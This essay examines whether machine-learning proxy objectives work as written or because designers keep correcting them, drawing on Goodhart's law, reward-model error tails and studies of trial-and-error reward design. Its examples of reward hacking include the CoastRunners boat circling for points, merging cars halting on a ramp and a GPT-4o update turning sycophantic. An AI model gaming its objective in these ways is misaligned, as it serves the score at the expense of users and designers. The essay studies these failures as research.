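# Whether machine-learning objectives work because people keep correcting them

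## Proxy objectives and how practitioners revise them

A proxy objective is a number that stands in for what the designers of a machine-learning system want. They may want an assistant that gives good advice, but a computer cannot optimise "good advice" directly. So they pick something measurable that usually accompanies it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to improve that number. This often works. Spam filters catch spam, and chatbots trained partly on human ratings give useful answers. But researchers have also collected many cases in which a system improved its number by doing something nobody wanted, and they disagree about how worrying those cases are.

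The disagreement is about whether the objectives that work in machine learning mostly worked as first written or worked because people corrected them. Suppose an engineer writes a reward for a walking robot, trains the robot, and it walks. If that was her first reward, the success is evidence that the reward was a good one. If it was her ninth, and she threw out the other eight after watching the robot earn reward by hopping, crawling or falling forward, the success owes a good deal to her corrections. Anyone who sees only the ninth reward will think reward-writing is more reliable than she does.

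### Losses, rewards and benchmark scores

A loss measures error on examples, and training reduces it. A spam filter's loss is high when the filter rates a message as harmless but a user has marked it as spam. The user wants to receive the mail that matters, but a simple loss treats blocking a job offer and blocking a newsletter as equal mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different behaviours, a reward scores them, and training shifts the system towards those that scored well. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers are one source of reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI added a signal from these buttons to one of its models in 2025. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone, and pleasing answers are often, but not always, sound.

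A benchmark score measures how well a system performs on a fixed set of tasks. One example is the share of programming exercises for which the system's code passes the tests. Even if no training algorithm uses the benchmark, it still influences development because researchers keep the designs that score well and drop the rest.

The true goal is what the designers want, whether or not they can write it down, and the proxy is the loss, reward or score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true worth of an output y given an input x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy, and they define the proxy gap as Δ = r\* − r̃. Even a large gap can be harmless, because problems start only when the proxy ranks two options in the wrong order. A proxy that overrates every answer by ten points, for example, still ranks the answers exactly as the true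 goal does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point with a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant.

A proxy ranks answers wrongly largely because of what it leaves out. Wang and colleagues find a characteristic omission in each of several kinds of reward now used to train language models. A reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, combines many considerations into one number, which an authoritative tone can raise. An AI judge passes its own blind spots on to the model being trained. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a careful derivation.

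Designers cannot look up r\*, so they need an evaluator (a person, a program or another model) to judge whether a system's behaviour serves the true goal. Evaluators also make mistakes, and Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures rather than treat it as infallible.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

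In the regressional variant, a score reflects both merit and noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. In the extremal variant, strong selection leads to cases where the earlier relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, the person using the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another party manipulates the measure for its own ends, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

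These mechanisms differ a great deal in severity. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional variant as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. If G and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and have the same variance, then on average half of a top candidate's lead in M is noise. Every inexact measure has this effect, but in the simple model the candidate with the highest M is still the best bet. It is just less good, on average, than its score suggests. The extremal, causal and adversarial variants can do more harm, because the score can rise while the result gets worse. Whether a given proxy will do damage therefore can't be predicted from Goodhart's law alone, because it depends on which mechanism operates and, as Manheim and Garrabrant stress, on how much optimization power somebody applies to the proxy.

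### The boat that never finished

The standard example of gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

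An agent playing a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared, while repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

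The assumption had been reasonable because people who play a racing game mostly want to finish, so their high scores and well-driven races tend to come together. Nothing in the agent's training favoured finishing, and its high scores no longer came with well-driven races. Clark and Amodei concluded that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, but sometimes lead to undesired or even dangerous actions.

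Gaming is raising the proxy in a way that does not serve the true goal, and an exploit is one way of doing so. Researchers also use the terms reward hacking, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation, and they disagree about what counts. Wang and colleagues require that the true reward get worse, while Wahi also includes cases where it stays the same. In Wahi's example from a production system, a prompt change raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The wider definition seems better, because a team that mistakes the higher approval rate for progress will stop trying to improve precision. Poor performance alone is not gaming. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that behaviour should count as reward hacking when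 the true reward falls below a threshold, and that merely imperfect behaviour above the threshold should not.

### The correction loop

The boat had outscored its human rivals, so somebody had to look at what it was doing to see the problem. Most reward design includes a step like this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which a designer specifies a proxy, trains an agent, observes its behaviour, and edits the proxy by hand to remove unwanted incentives. Booth, Knox and colleagues call the process ad hoc trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the same loop and records its joking name, "graduate student descent".

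Designers write a proxy based on the behaviour they have thought of, but training searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour they have not thought of. Exploits and honest successes both score highly, so inspection has to draw on evidence other than the proxy. Designers then revise the proxy and train again on the new version. Wahi distinguishes a system adapting to a fixed evaluator from the longer process in which people repair the evaluator and the system adapts to the repair. The two are easily confused, and a claim that a reward "works" could be based on observing either, so it helps to find out which.

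Commercial developers also correct their objectives, sometimes late. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that one reward signal had scored answers with such creatures above otherwise similar answers, and that the habit had spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality, one of ChatGPT's style settings. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the same habit.

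A more serious case involved the thumbs-up signal, which OpenAI used in an update to its GPT-4o model released on 25 April 2025. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People caught the fault only once the public had the model, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release. In its report on the incident, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

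Once a team has seen an exploit, it can patch the proxy, replace it, or abandon the project. A patch closes the exploit and leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged. For the boat, it would be enough to award points for each target only once per race. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues turn patching into an algorithm. They write the repaired reward as the original plus a correction term, r̂ = r_proxy + g, and learn g from preferences between pairs of runs, typically one by an agent trained on the current reward and one by a reference policy, such as a simple rule of thumb or an older controller. Their method keeps g near zero wherever the original reward already agreed with the preferences. Where the two disagreed, it favors lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's. This approach relies on the designer having got most of the reward right, with errors in only a few places. They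 conjecture that patching by hand can also eventually produce a usable reward, but slowly, and only with expertise that many specialists in medicine or transport lack.

Replacement discards the proxy and takes the signal from another source. For CoastRunners, Clark and Amodei suggested imitating human players, asking people to rate whole episodes, or inferring a reward from many similar games. They recognized that a replacement can also fail. An agent that learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher.

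Abandonment is the hardest response to study because a dropped project may leave no record, whereas a patched reward leaves earlier versions at least in someone's files. A count of the proxies now in use will miss dropped projects, which creates survivorship bias.

### Robust over what range?

A flawed proxy may never need correcting if nothing searches it very hard. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how capably a system searches for high values of the proxy. The simplest way to vary it is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers, the proxy scores them, and the user gets the top one. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains an exploit that the proxy scores above everything else. With n = 10, the user gets an exploit about 1 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and the proxy looks sound. With n = 1,000, the same flaw gives the user an exploit about 63 per cent of the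 time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) therefore treats two systems with the same evaluator but different pressure as different cases.

Optimization pressure in training grows with the learner's resources. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define this pressure as the effective range of policies (rules for choosing actions) available to an agent, and they vary it through model size, training time, fineness of control and quality of observation. In one of their simulations, cars merge onto a motorway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the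 cars on the ramp stuck. Of the nine flawed proxies they built, five led to a drop in the true reward.

A stricter requirement is that a proxy be safe however hard it is optimized. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by calling a proxy unhackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and ignores the kitchen, is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

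If the set contains every policy, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or is trivial, scoring every policy the same. But for any finite set of policies, a non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards always exists. *Correlated Proxies* rejects the definition of unhackability as too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it conservative. Nearly every proxy in use is hackable and optimised only to a limited degree, and Skalse and colleagues leave open whether such proxies can be safe.

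A proxy is robust if it keeps tracking the true goal, without further correction, over a stated range of optimisation pressure and situations. Average speed, for example, worked adequately for small networks on that ramp but badly for large ones. The range has to cover situations as well as pressure because, as Wahi points out, how far behaviour moves from its starting point does not determine how risky the change is. A small change can reach a nearby exploit, while a large one can stay where the proxy is accurate.

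In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while an agent whose capability is limited to the right level produces something valuable. They also acknowledge that most reward hacking in the literature is benign and that designers can typically fix it by modifying the objective.

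The definition includes the words "without further correction" because of such fixes. If engineers revise a reward twice while scaling up a network, each version may be robust at the sizes it was used for, but none across the full range. An outsider would see a system that worked at every size and might credit its success to a single reward, though engineers had used three.

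## The view that many proxies hold up on their own

Some proxies seem to have needed little revision. Image-classification researchers reused the same test sets for years, and developers of language models kept nearly the same training loss while their models grew more than a hundredfold. People who think the warnings about gaming are exaggerated take such cases as typical. They can also explain these cases without assuming that anyone was watching for exploits. A proxy's errors may cancel out, or the system may have no way to raise the proxy except by doing what its designers want. Each explanation holds only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet.

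### Errors that behave like noise

Suppose, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, that a proxy score U equals an answer's true worth V plus an independent error X. V and X each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and best-of-n sampling gives the user the answer with the highest U.

V and X enter the sum in the same way, so E[V | U = u] = u/2. U also follows a bell curve, with variance 1 + 1 = 2 and therefore a standard deviation of √2. If m_n is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve, the expected highest U is √2 · m_n, and half of that is true worth:

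E[V of the chosen answer] = √2 · m_n / 2 = m_n / √2

For n = 10, m_n is about 1.54 and the expected worth of the user's pick is 1.09. For n = 100, m_n is about 2.51 and the expected worth is 1.77. Picking at random would give 0. Picking by the flawed proxy gives about 71 per cent of what a perfect judge of V would get. A noisier proxy does worse but still helps. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the divisor becomes √5 and the expected worths fall to 0.69 and 1.12.

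In this model, more selection always brings more of the goal. John Wentworth therefore concludes in his essay *Constructing Goodhart* that noise alone doesn't cause a Goodhart effect, if that means a result worse than not optimising at all.

OpenAI saw gains from this kind of selection with WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. Choosing the answer with the highest reward model score out of only four significantly raised people's preference for the output, and choosing from 64 beat a version trained by reinforcement learning. These results fit the noise model, but they would also fit a reward model with serious exploits too rare to turn up among 64 answers.

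### When a few errors are enormous

The arithmetic depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* notes that fewer than one in a hundred draws above four standard deviations also exceed five. A very high score therefore tends to combine a fairly good answer with a fairly large error in its favor, because reaching that score through either one alone would take a far rarer draw.

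A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A single draw can be far larger than all the others. Suppose V still follows the bell curve, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Among 10,000 answers, the best V will be a little under 4, while the largest error will typically be over 100 and tens of points ahead of the next. Selecting on the proxy then in effect picks the answer with the largest error. Because the errors are unrelated to worth, that answer is on average no better than a random one. With only ten answers, the errors are small enough for V to influence the choice, so as the number of answers grows, the expected worth rises at first and then falls back towards zero.

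Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the goal V and the error X are independent, X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the average of V as the threshold t rises. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and V has no upper limit, the expectation grows without bound. "Catastrophic" is a dramatic word for the first case, in which the goal ends up where it would have been without any selection. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call this kind of failure weak, because over-optimising is useless, and call it strong when over-optimising does harm. They too find that the tail of the error determines which kind occurs.

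Developers usually try to contain reward errors by penalising a model for drifting from its starting version. The standard penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. This penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. With the 1/x² error, a model could raise its average reward by at least 5, at a KL divergence of about 0.04, by producing errors above 1,000 in 0.5 per cent of its outputs. If 0.0005 per cent of its outputs had errors above a million, its reward would rise by at least as much at a divergence below 0.0001, though its behaviour would barely change and it would be no more useful.

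The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look safer than that. The researchers scored tens of thousands of text samples with two open models and found distributions mostly close to a bell curve, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1 per cent of outputs would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

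Light tails are also not enough, because the favourable theorem requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. In one of their counterexamples, V follows the standard bell curve and the proxy is exactly right when V is above 1 or below −1. Only the middling answers get an error, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This proxy makes fewer mistakes than one that adds the same noise to every answer, yet it does much worse under heavy selection. An excellent answer can score 10 only if V is 10, whereas a middling one can do so with an error of about 9, which is far more likely. The highest scores therefore go to middling answers, and the expected V levels off at 1, whereas it would keep rising if every answer had the same noise. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but middling answers with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to score highly, so they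 come to dominate.)

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds a case in which a heavy-tailed error drives the expected goal to zero, and the lighter the tail, the faster this happens. So a developer can't certify a proxy by checking only the tail of its errors.

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a reason to expect dependence. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world where lifeless imitations of people far outnumbered real ones. Designers choose a proxy because it works in the situations they know, so its errors tend to be small there and may be large elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation in learned reward models whose tails look light. The noise model describes a proxy well while the search stays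 among familiar outputs, but it gives little assurance beyond them.

### A proxy on every path to the goal

Some proxies work because the system can affect the goal only through them. Wentworth explains this with the old story of Soviet nail factories whose managers had to maximise the number of nails and made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. In his simplified factory, the economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. A manager can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to run, because extra machines affect value only by changing that number. The number is not a safe guide for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller, and the count doesn't reflect the loss in size.

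Whether a proxy is sound therefore depends on the decision. Wentworth's general condition is that the proxy be a bottleneck, which means every causal path from what the system controls to the goal passes through it. In practice, the system usually also affects the goal through other variables, and it will sacrifice those to improve the proxy.

The goal must also keep rising with the proxy. A gardener's hose affects a plant only through the water it delivers, but too much water drowns the plant. A related problem arises when designers reward a necessary step as if it were valuable in itself. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If it stays at an intermediate step instead, it can collect M/20 on average for as long as it likes. The policy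 that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. A necessary step is a good proxy unless the system can profit by stopping there.

### Domains with no room for an exploit

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents trained on the score learn clever tricks and still play the game well when they far exceed human skill. The score failed as a reward in CoastRunners because targets reappeared, so the boat could collect points from the same few repeatedly. A Breakout agent can't do this because a broken brick stays broken until the player clears the wall. The agent can do little except move the paddle, and, barring bugs in the code, more training doesn't give it other options.

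The score is still an imperfect measure of what people want. Bricks farther back earn more points, so a high-scoring agent tends to aim for them first, even when a human player would rather finish the round quickly. The mismatch doesn't get much worse than this, because the game has no perverse solution for the agent to find. Skalse and colleagues' result that unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies also supports the view that proxies can hold up on their own.

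CoastRunners is also a small domain, so a small domain can still contain an exploit. Designers need to know that theirs contains none, and Breakout is simple enough for them to be fairly confident of that. An agent that handles email, money or software on the open internet has many more ways to raise a score, and its designers can't list them all or fully write down their own preferences about the results. Breakout is therefore poor evidence about how well proxies work for such agents.

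Designers can try to recreate a small domain by restricting the search. A quantiliser ranks ordinary options, such as plans a person might have proposed, by the proxy and picks at random from the top 1 per cent instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one ordinary option in a million is an exploit, the chance of picking an exploit is at most 1 in 10,000, however highly the exploits score. But a plan picked this way is unlikely to solve problems that people find hard, and those problems are often why they wanted a powerful optimiser.

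### Next-token prediction

Large language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. OpenAI trained both GPT-2 (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (2020, 175 billion parameters) on this loss, and developers have since kept it nearly unchanged for much larger models.

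A language model has few ways to lower its loss without predicting text better. Suppose that one word follows a certain phrase 70 per cent of the time and a single other word follows it the rest of the time. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. Accurate probabilities always give the lowest average loss. The model can't make the text easier to predict, because the text was fixed before training began. It can memorise its training text, but developers can detect this by measuring the loss on text they held back.

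Critics can reply that the loss holds up only because developers make corrections around it. Developers filter the training text beforehand and train the model further on other signals afterwards. OpenAI, for instance, trained reward models on human preferences because it wanted models like GPT-3 to give helpful and accurate answers. The critics are right about assistants, whose good behaviour comes from the whole training process and tells us little about what the loss would have produced alone. Choosing the text also changes the proxy, since the loss measures how well the model predicts whatever text developers supply. Removing duplicates is close to a patch, because repeated passages let a model lower its loss by memorising them.

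The narrower claim that next-token prediction is a robust proxy for predicting human text survives the objection. The loss has tracked that goal over a very wide range of optimisation pressure, including an enormous increase in model size, and developers have not had to rewrite the formula to stop larger models from exploiting it. It is a much weaker proxy for helpfulness, since a good predictor of human writing reproduces people's errors and biases along with their knowledge, and much of the later training deals with that problem. Anyone who cites next-token prediction as a success therefore has to specify whether they mean prediction or helpfulness.

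### When the easy gains run out

More capacity to optimise a proxy need not hurt the goal. A harsher view, modelled on overfitting, is that optimising a proxy effectively enough makes results on the goal worse, often much worse than if nobody had optimised at all. In overfitting, the loss on the training examples keeps falling as training continues, while the loss on new examples falls for a while and then climbs. But overfitting also provides a counterexample to the harsher view as a universal law. A curve with ten adjustable parameters may pass through ten data points only by swinging wildly between them, while a model with 10,000 can pass through all ten and still run smoothly from one to the next.

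*Constructing Goodhart* explains more precisely when the harm begins. A factory with a randomly chosen mould may be making giant, useless nails. Shrinking the mould then improves both the number of nails and their size, so the number looks like an excellent proxy. People readily agree to changes that have no downside, so Wentworth expects most real systems to have made them already. That leaves these systems at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. From there, increasing the number of nails must harm their size or strength. The overall result may still improve for a time if the factory had been making too few nails, but further increases eventually make it worse.

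A reader's comment on the essay, amended in a reply, illustrates this with a geometric example. The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, the only part anyone can measure, and the feasible options are the points of the unit disc, where x² + y² ≤ 1. From a start at x = 0 and y = 0.6, where the goal is 0.6, raising x raises the goal by the same amount until x reaches 0.8, at the edge of the disc. The goal is then 1.4, close to its maximum of √2 (about 1.41) at x = y ≈ 0.71. Beyond this point x can grow only if y shrinks. At x = 1, y is 0 and the goal has fallen to 1, which is half of its earlier gain lost but still higher than at the start. If the system had started at the maximum, every increase in x would have lowered the goal.

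A neural network starts training with random parameters, far inside the disc, so almost any sensible proxy will look good for a while. Early success is therefore weak evidence of how well the proxy will work at the edge.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) extend the analysis to any number of attributes. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, the proxy includes only J of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can take resources from it and use them to improve an attribute the proxy includes.

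Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and none can fall below zero. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. Maximising the sum of the first two raises each to about 7.1 but reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

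They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. The first is compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this does not show when a proxy does harm. In one example, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit the options to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25. This is slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where the total is 4, because x rises by about 2.25 while y falls by only 2. It is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the total is 6. Compactness also excludes every goal that has a worst possible value, though proxies can fail for such goals too.

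Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they started. The condition is plausible for many things people care about, but it doesn't always hold. If the goal is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5, the same choice maximises both. Neth also stresses that the results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm arrives, so a proxy could still work well for as long as anyone uses it.

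Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm also disappears if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitably built proxy then rises only when the goal does. The extra machines in the nail factory meet this condition, since they change neither the size nor the strength of the nails. Where designers can't meet it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having a person inspect the world at regular intervals and give the system a new proxy built from the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly between inspections, each new proxy leads to a better state than the last until the most important attributes matter equally.

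## The view that working proxies are the ones people repaired

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plan for regular inspections resembles the correction loop that many designers already follow. If most working proxies came out of that loop, part of the credit for their good record belongs to the people who revised them. The argument has four steps:

1. Practitioners watch for gaming while they develop a system.
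2. When they see a system gaming a proxy, they revise the proxy or drop it.
3. Their reports describe the final version and leave out the earlier ones.
4. Therefore, the share of visible proxies that work is higher than the share that would work without anyone's help.

The first three steps are empirical claims about what people do. The last step follows from them by counting, if training finds exploits in at least some first drafts.

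Suppose 100 teams each write a reward, and 60 of the rewards work as written, while training finds exploits in the other 40. If the teams repair 30 of those, 90 of the 100 published rewards work, and a reader who takes them for first drafts overestimates the reliability of first drafts by 30 percentage points. If the teams drop the 30 instead, 60 of the 70 published rewards work, or 86 per cent. But if 98 of the first drafts had worked, correction could have raised the success rate by at most 2 points. The argument therefore needs a fourth fact, the failure rate of first drafts, which is hard to find because reports leave the failures out.

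### What driving researchers left out of their papers

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) come close to making this argument in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and saw no blatant disasters like CoastRunners. They describe only one exploit, a mild one in which a racing agent kept to the middle of the track because it was rewarded for doing so, although the best line was elsewhere. They suggest that worse exploits may be missing because most of the designers had used trial and error. A designer who saw a catastrophic exploit would have tuned the reward until it went away.

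They had some evidence for this. They picked ten of the papers for closer study and wrote to the research groups behind them. Eight groups explained how they had arrived at their rewards. All had started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily.

A reader would have learned much less from the papers alone. Only one of the ten fully specified the reward, the discount factor (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay), the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors what the final problem was, so a reader would have little hope of reconstructing earlier versions from those papers.

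A printed formula does not show how it was corrected. A team training a self-driving car might lower the penalty for a collision because the car stays still, then add a penalty for crossing the centre line because it strays into oncoming traffic. The paper would show two penalties and a success rate, just as it would if the team had written that formula on the first try.

Engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo complain of a similar habit with vision models. In *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving*, Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues (2019) call it model survivorship bias: only the models with the best results survive or reach a report, and nobody says how often a model failed before its developers had tweaked it enough. They base this on more than ten years of experience in the field, but they didn't count anything.

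The driving rewards that came through trial and error were not sound in general. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher score. For example, the reward in the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points and the parked car earns none. The other two rewards correctly give the parked car a higher score. But even the more cautious of the two would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 do.

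A light crash penalty can help early in training, when an agent that crashes constantly may respond to a heavy one by never moving. It becomes a problem once the agent is skilled enough to trade a little more risk for a little more speed. The designers had tuned their rewards to the agents they had at the time, which falls far short of writing a robust proxy.

### Experts at work in a small grid

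*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey and several experiments on what trial and error does to rewards. Of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed, 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Together with the eight driving groups, this makes it fairly safe to say that people who write rewards by hand normally revise them, but it doesn't show why.

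The experiments use a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some of the routes. At each of 200 steps, an agent moves one square, eats, or drinks. It counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. Unusually, the designers can write down the true goal and check any proxy against it.

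A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest reward is the true goal, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But an agent that rarely eats gets little feedback from it, so a designer may add a small reward for not being thirsty, since drinking is a step towards eating. Adding such hints to speed up learning is called reward shaping.

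Booth and colleagues built rewards from nine possible values, removed those that plainly favoured drinking forever, and compared the remaining 5,196. They trained ten agents on each and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, in one comparison lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards again. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value, and at 0.8 it keeps 11 per cent.

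The two rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.07, which means that, ignoring ties, the rankings put a randomly chosen pair of rewards in the same order about 53.5 per cent of the time. Other changes to the discount factor and to the learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. One reward produced an average of between 5,000 and 20,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

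A smaller comparison, with 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, gave similar results. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, τ was between −0.08 and 0.13, and for the sixth it was 0.25. With so few rewards, most of these figures are still consistent with a modest correlation. Even so, anyone who uses a published experiment's reward with a different algorithm should treat that reward as an untested proxy.

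Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the grid. The participants came from four American research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten on the true goal earned a bonus. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two stayed with their first.

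The paper's headline figure is that 68 per cent of the experts overfitted their reward. This means 15 of the 22 experts, out of 30 in total, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easier layouts. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if the same person had rejected another that did clearly better with any of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger under one algorithm and submitted another that gave 1,031 under the same algorithm. That gap is large, but the test is easy to fail. A submitted reward fails if it does worse than a single rejected reward under a single algorithm by 20,000 steps, which is 2 per cent of the million steps in training.

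For their other main result, Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the best behaviour under the true goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 people, or 53 per cent, had submitted a reward that a perfect optimiser would maximise by neglecting the task.

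One of the faulty rewards shows how an expert can make this mistake. The participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. They then set the reward to 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone, values that each look sensible by themselves.

When the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the grid this participant used, an agent at the food eats for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty and earns about 10 points. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, and loses 9 points. It walks nine steps back, only hungry, and earns 2.7. The total is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and less if the agent becomes thirsty again on the way back. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn up to 0.3 per step,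 so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

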